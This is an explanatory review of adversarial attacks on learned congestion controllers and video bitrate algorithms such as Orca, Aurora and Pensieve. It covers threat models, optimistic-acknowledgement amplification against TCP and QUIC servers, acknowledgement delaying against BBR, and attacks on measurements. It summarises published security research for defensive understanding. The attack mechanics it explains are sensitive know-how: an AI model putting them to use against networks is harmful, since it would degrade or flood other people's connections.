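# Adversarial manipulation of learned congestion control and adaptive bitrate streaming: threat models, evidence and defences

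## How congestion controllers and video players use learned models

Congestion control determines how fast a computer sends data into a shared network. In adaptive bitrate streaming, a video player chooses the quality of the next piece of video every few seconds so that playback continues when the connection slows down. For decades, engineers wrote the rules for both by hand. Over roughly the last ten years, researchers have also trained neural networks to make these decisions, and at least one such model now runs in a product with millions of daily users. Both hand-written and learned controllers rely on measurements such as delay, loss and download speed, which other parties on the network can influence. Adversarial manipulation is the deliberate use of that influence to make a controller perform badly. The potential damage depends on which measurements the controller uses and how much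 a single decision can change the sending rate or video quality.

### Windows, queues and loss

Data crosses the internet in packets, typically of up to 1,500 bytes. The receiver returns short acknowledgements for the packets that arrive, and the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement is the round-trip time (RTT). The slowest link on the path is called the bottleneck. If packets reach it faster than it can pass them on, they wait in its buffer, and the time packets spend waiting in buffers is called queuing delay. When the buffer is full, the link drops any new packets that arrive. This is the usual cause of packet loss, but a phone moving from one base station to another can also lose packets on an otherwise idle network.

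Several senders normally share a bottleneck, and each has to find its own sending rate. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2018) points out that a sender typically has no explicit information about how many competitors there are, which rules they follow, how fast the link is or how large its buffer is. The sender must rely on what it can infer from when acknowledgements arrive and which ones are missing.

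The congestion controller is the part of the sender that uses this to decide how much data may be in the network at once. Most controllers act through the congestion window, the amount of data that the sender may have sent but not yet had acknowledged. In a simple case, the right window size is the bandwidth-delay product, which is the bottleneck's bandwidth multiplied by the RTT when the queues are empty. A window of exactly that size keeps the link busy and the queue empty. For a bottleneck of 48 megabits per second (Mbps) and an RTT of 40 milliseconds, it is 48,000,000 × 0.04 = 1,920,000 bits, which is 240 kilobytes, or 160 packets of 1,500 bytes.

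With a window of 80 packets, the same sender would spend half of every round trip waiting, and its utilisation (the share of the available bandwidth that it uses) would be 50%. With a window of 320 packets, the link would be fully busy, but the surplus 160 packets would sit in the buffer and take another 40 milliseconds to drain, doubling the RTT without raising throughput. If the buffer holds twice the bandwidth-delay product, the size that *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses to test congestion controllers, packets are lost only when the window passes 480. By then the RTT has tripled to 120 milliseconds.

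The controller must keep the window near a value that the sender cannot observe and that changes whenever a competing flow starts or stops. Hand-written, rule-based controllers differ mainly in the signal they use. Cubic, the default in Linux, enlarges the window until packets are lost and then cuts it. Vegas uses delay, comparing the throughput it would expect on an empty path with the throughput it measures. BBR keeps running estimates of the bottleneck's bandwidth and the minimum RTT, and multiplies them to get the bandwidth-delay product.

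Each of these signals can mislead a controller even without an attack. When Jay and colleagues dropped 1% of packets at random on a 30 Mbps link, Cubic treated the losses as congestion and failed to fill the link. Chen and colleagues note that delay-based controllers are sensitive to measurement noise and may leave bandwidth unused. BBR cannot measure the true minimum RTT when a competing flow never lets the queue empty. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, observed this problem when BBRv3 competed with Cubic through a large buffer.

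These failures are the main argument for using learned models. Random loss doesn't depend on the sending rate, whereas congestion loss rises with it. A short history of rates and losses is therefore enough to tell the two apart, even if nobody has written a good rule for doing so.

### Reinforcement learning, Aurora and Orca

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. At each step the model receives an observation, here a list of measurements such as delay, throughput or loss. A function called the policy, in these systems a neural network, turns the observation into an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over many steps. Including later rewards matters a lot in congestion control because sending too fast raises throughput at first and causes queues and losses later. When Jay and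 colleagues trained a controller on immediate reward alone, it failed to learn a useful policy.

The controller in that experiment was Aurora, one of the early attempts to hand the whole job to a neural network. Aurora divides time into short intervals and sets one sending rate for each. Its observation covers the last several intervals and has three parts:

- how quickly latency is rising or falling;
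- the current latency divided by the lowest latency so far on the connection;
- the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

Jay and colleagues avoided absolute values such as latency in milliseconds, so that a policy trained on one type of link would work on others. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. An output of 1 raises the sending rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 lowers it by about as much.

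Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. One extra percentage point of loss lowers the reward by 20, which two extra packets per second would offset. That is a fairly light penalty on the links that Jay and colleagues used for training, which carried 100 to 500 packets per second. After training on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, the policy came close to full utilisation on links of 1 to 128 Mbps, though these tests had only one sender on the link. Mazilu and colleagues, who had studied Aurora in earlier work, report that it performs poorly in realistic networks, particularly when several flows compete.

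Aurora does away with the hand-written rules. Orca keeps them and puts a learned policy on top. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, who build on Orca, describe a design with two levels. Cubic does the fine-grained work and adjusts the window with each acknowledgement. At regular intervals a neural network looks at how things have gone and rescales the window that Cubic has arrived at. Its observation consists of six quantities, recorded over the last several intervals: average throughput, average loss rate, average queuing delay, the number of valid acknowledgements, the time since the previous report and a smoothed RTT. From these the policy produces one number, *a*, between −1 and 1, and the sender applies the rule

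final window = 2^(2*a*) × Cubic's window

An output of 0 leaves Cubic's window unchanged, 0.5 doubles it, 1 quadruples it and −1 cuts it to a quarter. If Cubic has settled on the ideal 160 packets in the example above, Orca's policy can set the window anywhere from 40 packets, which leaves three quarters of the link idle, to 640, which overflows even a buffer of twice the bandwidth-delay product. Aurora's output of 1, by comparison, changes the rate by 2.5%.

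During training, Orca's reward follows a measure known as power, which is throughput divided by delay:

reward = [(throughput − ζ × loss) / delay′] ÷ [maximum throughput / minimum delay]

The constant ζ sets how heavily loss counts. The term delay′ equals the minimum delay as long as the measured delay stays below β times that minimum, where β is a constant greater than 1, so a short queue doesn't lower the score. Above that threshold, delay′ is the measured delay. A sender that matches the highest throughput seen so far, with no loss and hardly any queue, scores 1. If the delay then rises to three times the minimum, and that is above the threshold, the score drops to a third. Halving the throughput with an empty queue would lower the score only to a half.

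The formula's two reference values, the maximum throughput and the minimum delay, come from the sender's own past measurements and can be wrong. Mazilu and colleagues started an Orca flow on a link where a Cubic flow had already filled a large buffer. Orca never measured the path with an empty queue, and it got almost no bandwidth. The researchers attribute this to Orca's dependence on the minimum RTT and maximum bandwidth it has observed.

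### Pensieve and adaptive bitrate streaming

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and encodes every chunk at several bitrates. The player downloads chunks one after another into a buffer, which playback drains at one second of video per second. If the buffer empties, the picture freezes until the next chunk arrives. This stall is called rebuffering. The adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm, a rule or model, picks the bitrate of the next chunk.

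On a 2 Mbps connection, a four-second chunk of video encoded at 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps) contains 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to download, so the player's buffer shrinks by 4.6 seconds. At 1,200 kbps, the chunk takes 2.4 seconds and the buffer grows by 1.6 seconds. A player with a long buffer can choose the higher bitrate once or twice without stalling. Some hand-written ABR algorithms average recent download speeds and choose the highest bitrate below that average. Others use only the buffer level, and a third family, model-predictive control, forecasts throughput and plans several chunks ahead.

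Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, introduced, replaces the rule with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They trained it in a simulator that replays recorded network traces and gets through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, give the make-up of its observation, which comes to 25 numbers:

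| Input | Count |
|---|---|
| Throughput while downloading each of the last eight chunks | 8 |
| Download time of each of the last eight chunks | 8 |
| Size of the next chunk at each available bitrate | 6 |
| Seconds of video in the playback buffer | 1 |
| Chunks left in the video | 1 |
| Bitrate of the last chunk | 1 |

Sixteen of Pensieve's 25 inputs come directly from the speed and timing of recent downloads, and the buffer level, another input, also depends on them. The model outputs a score for each of six bitrates: 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kbps. In deployment, such a policy usually picks the bitrate with the highest score. Each bitrate is at least one and a half times the one below it, so a change in the inputs either has no effect on the next chunk or changes it visibly.

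The reward is a score for quality of experience (QoE), which Mao and colleagues took over from earlier work on model-predictive control. For a video of *N* chunks it is

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk *n*, q turns a bitrate into a quality score, Tₙ is the stall time in seconds that downloading the chunk caused, and μ is the price of one second of stalling. The last sum charges for every change of quality, up or down. In the simplest version q is the bitrate itself in Mbps and μ is 4.3, so that a one-second stall cancels out a whole chunk at the top bitrate. Three chunks at 1.2, 2.85 and 2.85 Mbps with half a second of stalling score 6.9 for bitrate, minus 2.15 for the stall, minus 1.65 for the jump after the first chunk, which leaves 3.1.

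Other versions of q give different numbers for the same session. One that favours high definition gives the six bitrates scores of 1, 2, 3, 12, 15 and 20, and sets μ to 8. Moving from 1,200 to 1,850 kbps raises q by 9 points per chunk in this version, compared with 0.65 in the simple one. A report that a disturbance reduced a player's QoE by some percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the experimenters used.

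On recorded traces and a few real networks, Mao and colleagues found that Pensieve's average QoE was 12 to 25% above that of the best existing scheme. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) reported less favourable results from a larger trial, in which they ran a public website that streamed live television and randomly assigned each session to an algorithm. Pensieve stalled for 0.17% of the time, against 0.19% for a simple buffer-based rule, and its picture quality was slightly lower. Yan and colleagues concluded that the traces used to develop the newer algorithms had probably not captured enough of the internet's variability. Their own scheme, which beat the simple rule, used a neural network only to predict how long a chunk would take to arrive and chose chunks with classical planning.

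### Actions that change the next measurement

Orca sets a window and Pensieve picks a video quality, and Orca acts far more often. Both act repeatedly on measurements of a network they do not control, and each action changes the next measurement. If Orca's policy picks too large a window, the next report shows a longer queue. If Pensieve's picks too high a bitrate, the next observation contains a shorter buffer and a longer download time.

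The loop can also sustain an error. While checking their simulator, Mao and colleagues played a video over an emulated 6 Mbps link at four fixed bitrates and recorded lower throughput in the low-bitrate runs, although the link was the same. The player's pauses between downloads had caused the sender to fall back to the slow ramp-up used at the start of a connection, and small chunks finished downloading before the connection got up to speed. A player that requests low-quality video can therefore measure low throughput and keep requesting low quality as a result. Mao and colleagues removed the effect by disabling the fallback on the video server.

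The throughput a video player measures also depends on the congestion controller beneath it. Gil Pereira, Schmidt and Herfet (2018), in *Cross-Layer Effects on Training Neural Algorithms for Video Streaming*, retrained Pensieve and ran it over Cubic and BBR on a link that lost 2% of its packets. QoE was better over BBR, which maintained its throughput while Cubic backed off. Disruption to the congestion controller will therefore often affect the viewer too, even if nothing has interfered directly with the player's inputs.

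### Learned controllers in real use

In general-purpose congestion control, learned models are still mostly confined to research. In October 2025, Mazilu and colleagues described the field as "in its early days" and contrasted it with the widely used Cubic and BBR. The 13 reinforcement-learning schemes in their overview are prototypes that researchers have run in emulated networks. When they changed the bandwidth and base RTT every ten seconds in their own tests, Cubic and BBR both tracked the changes better than Orca or the other learned controllers, which may be one reason for the slow uptake. Chen and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still treat wide deployment as a future prospect.

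Learned models are further along in video. Yan and colleagues mention that a scheme similar to Pensieve raised bitrate by 1.6% in a test at Facebook. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) reports a production trial of LingXi, which adjusts one parameter of an existing algorithm, HYB, and leaves the choice of bitrate to HYB. The trial covered 8% of traffic, some 30 million daily users, and stall time fell by about 1.3%. *Human-in-the-Loop Bandwidth Estimation* (Khairy, Mittag and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented deployment of a learned policy, in Microsoft Teams. A neural network estimates the available bandwidth every 60 milliseconds, and this estimate determines the bitrates at which a call's audio and video are sent. Microsoft trained the network on records of roughly a million calls and compared it with the previous hand-written estimator in a two-week test on more than 25 million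 calls. The share of user-rated calls that were rated poor fell from 1.8% to 1.6%, while the measured scores for audio and video quality barely changed. The model's main inputs are the receiving rate, one-way delay, loss and jitter (the variation in packet timing), all of which the receiving computer calculates from the arriving packets.

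## Who can influence what a controller measures

Teams estimates bandwidth from packet arrivals, and neither person on a call controls the path those packets take. A router on that path can delay packets, and somebody else's download can lengthen the queue. Where the sender does the measuring, the receiver can also misreport what arrived. All of these change what a controller measures, but they require different access and allow different interference, so security researchers start from a threat model, which states the attacker's position on the network, powers, knowledge and aim. A result for one threat model may not carry over to another, since a controller that copes well with a hostile router can still fail against a dishonest receiver.

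### Positions on the network

*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) describes three positions from which an attacker can feed misleading signals to systems that adjust themselves to live traffic. The weakest is a compromised host, a computer the attacker has taken over and can use to inject packets and alter whatever it sends and receives. An on-path attacker has intercepted one or more links and can record, modify, delay, drop or inject packets there, but cannot break encryption. A network operator can do all this on every link and can also change the network's configuration, for example to send someone's traffic along a longer route. Even if the operator is honest, an outsider can gain the same powers by tricking an employee into giving up a password.

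For all three, Meier and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the system's code and parameter values, and lacks only secrets such as encryption keys. This assumption is realistic for BBR, whose Linux source code is public, but more debatable for a trained policy that a company keeps on its own servers.

Congestion control adds two positions that an attacker can occupy without breaking into anything. One is the receiver at the far end of the connection, whose owner can change its software at will. The other is a competing flow, which is any traffic that shares the victim's bottleneck. Cloudflare's *Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks* (2025) describes the ordinary case, in which a new connection probes for capacity on a full link and causes packet loss, which prompts the existing connection to slow down. Congestion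 control is supposed to work that way, so hostile competition is hard to tell from normal competition. In Mazilu and colleagues' experiment, the Orca flow got almost no bandwidth because a Cubic flow had already filled the buffer, although the Cubic flow was not an attack.

The positions overlap, since a compromised host can serve as a misbehaving receiver or send competing traffic. They give access to different signals:

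| Position | Delay | Loss | Acknowledgements | Throughput | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised host | Delays packets on its own connections | Discards packets on its own connections | Sends false ones on its own connections | Slows its own connections | Sends false reports about its own sessions |
| Misbehaving receiver | Misstates how long it held an acknowledgement | Conceals losses or invents them | Acknowledges data that has not arrived | Raises or lowers the sender's estimate | Sends false reports |
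| Competing flow | Lengthens the queue | Fills the buffer | Delays them if it shares the return path | Takes a share of the link | Worsens the real quality only |
| On-path attacker | Holds packets back | Drops packets | Over TCP, forges them; over QUIC, only delays or drops them | Lowers it | Worsens the real quality; cannot alter encrypted reports |
| Network operator | Holds packets back on any link, or lengthens the route | Drops packets on any link | Same as on-path | Sets rate limits | Same as on-path, for many users at once |

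Few systems use the signal in the last column. Meier and colleagues give the example of Pytheas, which pools quality reports from many viewers and makes one decision for the whole group.

### What encryption protects

TCP and QUIC differ in the acknowledgements column because of encryption. TCP sends its headers unencrypted, and nothing in them except a random starting number shows that an acknowledgement is genuine, so anyone on the path can rewrite one. QUIC encrypts acknowledgements together with the data and adds a cryptographic check to detect tampering.

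According to *RFC 9000*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's QUIC standard, an on-path attacker cannot alter the authenticated part of a packet and have the receiver accept it. The receiver discards the altered packet, so tampering with a QUIC acknowledgement has the same effect as dropping it. Protection is weaker for the first packets of a connection, because an observer can work out their keys. The standard also acknowledges that an on-path attacker can still delay, reorder or drop packets, and that this can reduce a connection's throughput.

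*RFC 9002* (2021), the IETF's companion standard on loss detection and congestion control, also concedes, in more general terms, that congestion control relies on signals from "unauthenticated entities", namely delay, loss and congestion marks. A router sets a congestion mark, which is a flag on a packet, to report a growing queue without dropping anything. The flag sits in the outermost header, which QUIC does not encrypt, so a party on the path can set it and slow the sender down. The standard also notes that an observer can often recognise acknowledgement-only packets by their size. An attacker may therefore be able to single out and delay an acknowledgement without being able to read it.

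Encryption protects a video player's measurements even less. Anyone who can slow the packets can change the download speeds and times that make up most of Pensieve's observation, without reading or altering a byte.

### Misbehaving receivers

Encryption does not protect against the receiver, because the receiver holds the keys. In *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (Savage, Cardwell and colleagues, 1999), the attacker is a web client trying to get its pages sooner. The client can do this because its acknowledgements control the server's sending rate. In slides for the paper, Savage and colleagues explain that designers had overlooked this case because clients appear only to receive data, and servers, which could easily send too fast, have little reason to.

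Savage and colleagues found three ways a receiver could use acknowledgements to exploit a TCP sender. Senders of the time enlarged the window once per acknowledgement, so a receiver could make it grow faster by splitting one acknowledgement into many. It could also repeat an acknowledgement, which the sender took as a sign that further packets had left the network. Or it could acknowledge data before the data arrived, which makes the path look faster and hides any losses. With this third technique, called optimistic acknowledgement, the receiver may lose data permanently, because the sender will not resend a packet that the receiver claims to have.

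A client made by changing fewer than 75 lines of Linux code fetched most web pages in two round trips. The client worked against all the popular operating systems, although Linux was immune to the first technique and Windows NT to the second. The flaw was in the TCP specification, which the operating systems had followed correctly. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* later treated the third technique, optimistic acknowledgements, purely as a means of denial of service. One attacker sends these acknowledgements to many servers at once so that their traffic floods the network. In the worst case, the servers send 30 million times as much traffic as the attacker.

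The problem persists in QUIC. Navarre and Bonaventure (2025), in *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers*, tested 16 QUIC servers and found 11 open to optimistic acknowledgements, including those of Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba. Although their client was behind a 5 Mbps link, Microsoft's server sent it up to 1.5 Gbps for about two seconds before detecting an impossible acknowledgement and closing the connection, and Alibaba's sent 100 to 300 Mbps for 50 seconds. QUIC's encryption helped the attacker because it prevented a firewall between the two computers from inspecting the acknowledgements. A server can detect such a receiver by skipping packet numbers, but the QUIC standard makes this optional and the 11 servers did not do it. Cloudflare, whose server software was among the 11, patched its network by mid-May 2025 and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

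BBR hindered the attack on one server but helped it on another. The first server reduced its window without any loss, as BBR does from time to time. The client did not account for this and acknowledged packets that the server had not yet sent, which revealed the attack. The second server did not check for such acknowledgements. Its sending rate under attack was more than twice as high with BBR as with Cubic, which Navarre and Bonaventure attribute to the lower RTT that early acknowledgements produce.

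A receiver can also misreport time. A QUIC acknowledgement includes how long the receiver held it before sending it, and the sender subtracts that delay from the measured RTT. If the RTT is 40 milliseconds on an empty path and a queue adds another 40, a receiver that falsely reports a 40-millisecond hold brings the sender's adjusted RTT back to 40, as if there were no queue. In August 2025 Ren, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the IETF's QUIC mailing list about experiments with this on a 30 Mbps link. Controllers that rely on delay, such as Vegas, sent too much, and a competing flow lost up to half its throughput, or more than half if it used Cubic.

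Christian Huitema replied that the QUIC standards contain some checks. For example, the sender takes its minimum RTT from the raw measurement, so a false report can hide a queue but cannot make the path look shorter than it is. Gorry (2025), another participant, argued that a sender always has to trust its peer to some degree, and would not include a malicious receiver in the security model. That position is reasonable if only the sender is at risk, but in Ren's experiments the harm was to a third party who had not chosen to trust the receiver.

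None of these experiments involved a neural network, but learned controllers use the same signals. If a version of Orca ran over QUIC and calculated its smoothed RTT from QUIC's adjusted measurements, it would use the false value as Vegas does.

### Manipulating the acknowledgements that BBR receives

Many older attacks relied on controllers treating each lost packet as a sign of congestion. BBR does not do this, so it is a useful test of how well a carefully designed rule-based controller resists manipulation. In *aBBRate* (2020), Peterson, Jero and colleagues ran 30,297 attack strategies against the first Linux version of BBR. Each strategy specified what to do with acknowledgements (delay, drop, alter or add them) in each phase of BBR's operation. To generate the strategies, the researchers first worked out BBR's phases from documentation, talks and source code. They also wrote an algorithm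 that infers the current phase from the traffic alone.

Of these strategies, 8,859 (29%) disrupted the connection: 4,820 stalled it, 4,025 slowed it and 14 made it send faster. All the successful ones came from an on-path attacker. BBR resisted split, repeated and bunched acknowledgements, which had worked against older controllers.

The researchers grouped the successful strategies into five types and repeated each with different amounts of competing traffic on a 100 Mbps link. These are the BBR flow's average rates in Mbps:

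| Manipulation | 1 competing Cubic flow | 32 competing Cubic flows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 3.9 |
| Acknowledging data early | 287.4 | 76.8 |
| Delaying acknowledgements | 3.6 | 14.2 |
| Causing repeated timeouts | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Withholding acknowledgements after a timeout | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Acknowledging lost data | 7.0 | 0.01 |

A rate of 287 Mbps is almost three times what the link can carry, so most of those packets never arrived. The rate rose because BBR periodically sends 25% faster than its bandwidth estimate for one round trip and, if acknowledgements come back at the higher rate, adopts that rate as its new estimate. The bottleneck normally limits how fast acknowledgements can return. Early acknowledgements remove that limit, so every probe raises the estimate. They also halved the RTT that BBR measured, to 10 milliseconds, so the eight-round-trip probing cycle took only 80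 milliseconds. Thirteen cycles, which take just over a second, multiply the rate by 1.25¹³, or about 18. In one run it rose from 6 to 800 Mbps in less than two seconds.

Delayed acknowledgements have the opposite effect and make BBR's rate keep falling. They arrive in clumps with gaps between them, so every new bandwidth sample is below the current estimate, and the older, higher samples expire after ten round trips. New Reno, an older controller that relies on loss, also slowed down but then held a steady rate. Peterson and colleagues conclude that all five types of attack remain effective under heavy competing traffic, but their figures don't fully support this for delay. With 32 competing flows, the attacked connection averaged 14.2 Mbps, compared with 3.9 Mbps when left alone.

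QUIC's encryption would block the only method Peterson and colleagues found for an on-path attacker to make BBR send too fast. All 14 strategies that sped BBR up relied on acknowledging data early, which requires forging an acknowledgement in transit. The attacker could still slow BBR by delaying acknowledgements, which requires no forgery and, as Peterson and colleagues note, would also work against QUIC. Withholding all acknowledgements will stall any protocol.

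### PCC and two rates that look alike

PCC falls between hand-written rules and trained policies. It chooses its rate by running small experiments during the connection, rather than by following a fixed response to loss or delay. It sends slightly above its current rate for a short interval and slightly below it for another, scores both intervals with a formula that combines throughput and loss, and moves towards the better-scoring rate. If the scores are too close to separate, it repeats the experiment with a larger step, up to 5%. It learns online from these trials, without a neural network or a training phase.

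PCC tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower sending rate and compares their scores. Meier and colleagues argue that an on-path attacker who knows the scoring formula can defeat this comparison by dropping a few packets in the interval that would have scored higher, so that both rates look equally good. PCC then widens the gap between the two rates to its maximum and keeps it there. A flow at 20 Mbps would keep swinging between 19 and 21 Mbps.

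A 5% swing is a small loss, but the flow may lose more because it no longer adapts. If 50 Mbps became available and the attacker could keep the two scores equal, the flow would stay near 20 Mbps, 60% below the available rate.

Meier and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could do this to many flows with a common destination, causing large fluctuations in traffic there. This would require the flows to rise and fall together. If 1,000 flows of 20 Mbps each vary by 1 Mbps either way in step, the total varies by 1,000 Mbps either way. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically varies by only about 32 Mbps.

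Meier and colleagues argue for the PCC attack entirely from the published design and report no measurements of it. In the same paper, they simulated an attack on Blink, a system that reroutes traffic when many connections start resending packets, and the results matched their calculations. An attacker targeting PCC would have to follow its test intervals closely in real time. Meier and colleagues consider this feasible because the interval depends on the RTT, which programmable network switches can track.

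### What a neural policy adds

Learned controllers, like rule-based controllers and PCC, are exposed to manipulation because they act on signals that other parties can change. Chen and colleagues tested the learned controllers Orca and Canopy, along with BBR and Vegas, because all four rely on an estimate of the minimum RTT.

After finding that early acknowledgements speed BBR up, Peterson and colleagues could identify the rule responsible, calculate how fast the rate would grow, and explain why bunched acknowledgements have no effect. A neural policy such as Orca's has no written rules to analyse in this way. Orca's designers know the limits of its output, but not which combination of delays and losses will produce either extreme.

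Encryption may protect a learned controller less than it protects BBR. On an established QUIC connection, an on-path attacker can still delay packets, drop them or add congestion marks. A typical rule-based controller responds to all three by lowering its rate. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a neural policy's output always falls as delay rises. Some sequence of delays might raise it, and an attacker could then make the sender overload the network without forging anything. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular policy has this weakness.

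The second difference is how an attacker can study the controller. Meier and colleagues observe that a successful attack needs a model of the control logic. For BBR, Peterson and colleagues built that model by hand and then tested it with thousands of file transfers. For a neural policy, the trained weights are a complete model. Anyone who has them can calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input, and can test millions of observations without sending a packet. If a company ships the same weights in every copy of its software, a weakness in one copy exists in all of them.

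But this advantage has limits. To use an input that fools the policy on their own computer, attackers have to reproduce its values by delaying or dropping real packets, and every response of the controller changes what it measures next. A copy is also not strictly necessary. Chen and colleagues trained their adversary by letting it interact with running controllers, including BBR and Vegas as well as the two learned ones. Automated search also works on recent rule-based designs. *AdvNet* (2026) generated network conditions that pushed version 3 of BBR into retransmission timeouts, during which a sender waits before trying again.

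Meier and colleagues single out neural networks as particularly exposed when anyone on the internet can send them inputs. They are discussing a proposal to run small neural networks inside switches, and the evidence they cite comes from computer vision, where a few stickers on a street sign can mislead a self-driving car. This is a good reason to test learned congestion controllers, but it doesn't establish that they are more fragile than BBR.

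### Four different aims

An attacker's simplest aim is to slow a victim's connection. Peterson and colleagues give the example of someone who degrades connections to one service so that its videos arrive in low resolution. Anyone on the network path can do this crudely by dropping most of the packets, so manipulating the controller is worthwhile only if a small disturbance that looks like ordinary network noise does similar damage.

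Making a sender transmit too fast mainly harms others. In the tests on BBR, the competing flow got no bandwidth until the attacked flow had finished. The sender's own network also suffers, as when the QUIC servers sent hundreds of megabits per second to a client on a 5 Mbps link. A misbehaving receiver is well placed to carry out this kind of attack.

An attacker may instead want bandwidth for its own traffic. It can slow down competing flows or get its own sender to take more than its share. The BBR experiments illustrate the first method, since the competing flow gained bandwidth whenever the attacked flow slowed down or stalled. The greedy web client of 1999 used the second method.

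The fourth aim is to stop progress. When a TCP connection stalls in the way Peterson and colleagues describe, Linux keeps trying for more than 15 minutes before giving up, and the application receives no error during that time. The viewer sees rebuffering, which can also happen on a working connection if false measurements lead the player to request a bitrate the link cannot carry.

These aims require different measurements. For example, an attacker who makes the window too large can leave the sender's utilisation at 100% while queuing delay rises for everyone on the link. An experiment that measured only the sender's utilisation would miss this damage.

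## Altering a measurement, altering the network, and what counts as harm

A feature-level perturbation changes a number in a controller's observation after the controller has measured it. An environment-level perturbation changes the network itself, for example by lowering its bandwidth, and the controller then measures the new conditions correctly. Researchers have tested controllers with both kinds of perturbation and reported how far performance fell. Those figures need careful interpretation because an attacker may be unable to produce the altered numbers, and some network conditions are so bad that no controller could perform well in them.

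### Two places to interfere

If x is the observation and π the policy, the controller normally takes the action π(x). Under a feature-level perturbation, the action becomes π(x + s), where s contains a change to each measurement, each within a limit. Chen and colleagues, for example, altered only the minimum RTT, by up to 5% in some tests and up to 50% in others. If the true minimum is 40 milliseconds, the wider limit allows any value from 20 to 60. A controller that multiplies this value by the bandwidth, as BBR does, would then estimate the bandwidth-delay product of a 48 Mbps link at anywhere from 80 to 240 packets, instead of the correct 160.

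The formal model for this is the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds a set B(x) for every true state x, which contains the false versions that an attacker may substitute for it. Each step then runs as follows:

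1. The attacker replaces the true state x with some x + s from B(x).
2. The policy outputs the action a = π(x + s).
3. The reward and the next state follow from a and the true x.

Because of the third step, a false reading does no harm unless it changes the action. Even an attacker with complete control over Orca's inputs could only pick a multiplier between a quarter and four at each step.

For a fixed policy, the attacker's task is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the action is s and the reward is the damage. Attackers can therefore use reinforcement learning too, and may accept a small effect now to get a longer queue or an emptier buffer to exploit later. The model simplifies by treating x as a full description of the network. Orca's six quantities are much less than that, since they don't show how many flows share the link.

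In an environment-level attack, the attacker picks a sequence e = (u₀, u₁, …, u_T₋₁), where u_t gives the link's bandwidth, delay and perhaps loss rate during step t. The policy always receives true readings, which depend on both the sequence and the policy's earlier actions. The limits apply to the network. *AdvNet* allows bandwidths of 1 to 100 Mbps and latencies of 5 to 100 milliseconds, and holds each setting for 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Chen and colleagues also had to limit how fast the bandwidth could change on average, because their unrestricted attacker simply switched the link back and forth between 1 and 96 Mbps.

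Limits of this kind make a sequence plausible as network behaviour, but an attacker may still be unable to create it. An attacker on the path can slow packets down but cannot make a 20 Mbps link carry 100 Mbps, so they can only create sequences that stay below the link's natural capacity. An attacker using a competing flow is even more limited, because the delay that flow can cause depends on the size of the buffer. A buffer of 100 full-size packets on a 12 Mbps link adds at most 100 milliseconds.

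### Readings that no network can produce

Measurements of the same network depend on one another, and a feature-level perturbation can make them inconsistent. Suppose a player running Pensieve downloads a four-second chunk at 1,850 kbps, which is 7.4 megabits, in 3.7 seconds. The throughput reading is 2 Mbps. If an attacker raises that reading to 3 Mbps but leaves the download time at 3.7 seconds, the two values imply a chunk of 11.1 megabits, 50% larger than the one the player requested.

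A buffer reading below four seconds is also impossible, because Pensieve chooses each bitrate just after a four-second chunk of video arrives. Each throughput measurement stays in the observation for eight decisions. An attacker who chooses new changes at every decision could therefore make the same download appear as 2 Mbps in one observation and 3 Mbps in the next, which no network could do.

An observation is realisable if the attacker could produce it by manipulating actual packets. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) applies this condition to traffic classifiers, which infer from packet sizes and timings what a connection carries, such as a game or a voice call. If a network operator sends games over a faster route, the developer of another application has a reason to make its traffic look like a game.

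Such a classifier usually reduces a packet sequence p to a list of features φ(p), such as statistics on packet sizes and gaps, and then assigns the label f(φ(p)). Standard attacks on neural networks calculate how to change each feature in order to change the label. But there is no general way to get back from features to packets. The altered list may match no valid packet sequence at all, or only one that is beyond the attacker's powers. Jin and Apostolaki therefore define an attack as a change δ to the packets, which succeeds if

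f(φ(δ(p))) ≠ f(φ(p))

and the traffic still serves its original purpose. Delaying the packets of a voice call until they resemble web browsing may fool the classifier, but it fails the second condition because the call becomes unusable. Their tool, PANTS, uses a standard attack to propose altered features. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical rules, then searches for a permitted packet sequence that comes close to them.

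Even under these restrictions, an attacker who controlled the end hosts could fool three types of neural classifier in 81%, 94% and almost 100% of attempts. Showing that one false observation is unrealisable is therefore a weak defence, because a similar one may be realisable.

A test that tightly limits changes to features can also miss attacks that are easy to carry out. Jin and Apostolaki point out that inserting one dummy packet into a flow can shift its features by more than such limits allow. In video streaming, an attacker who throttles Pensieve's download from 2 Mbps to 0.5 Mbps lowers the throughput reading by 75% and quadruples the download time. A test that varied each input by 10% would miss this attack. Feature-level results therefore don't give an upper or a lower bound on what an attacker on the network could achieve.

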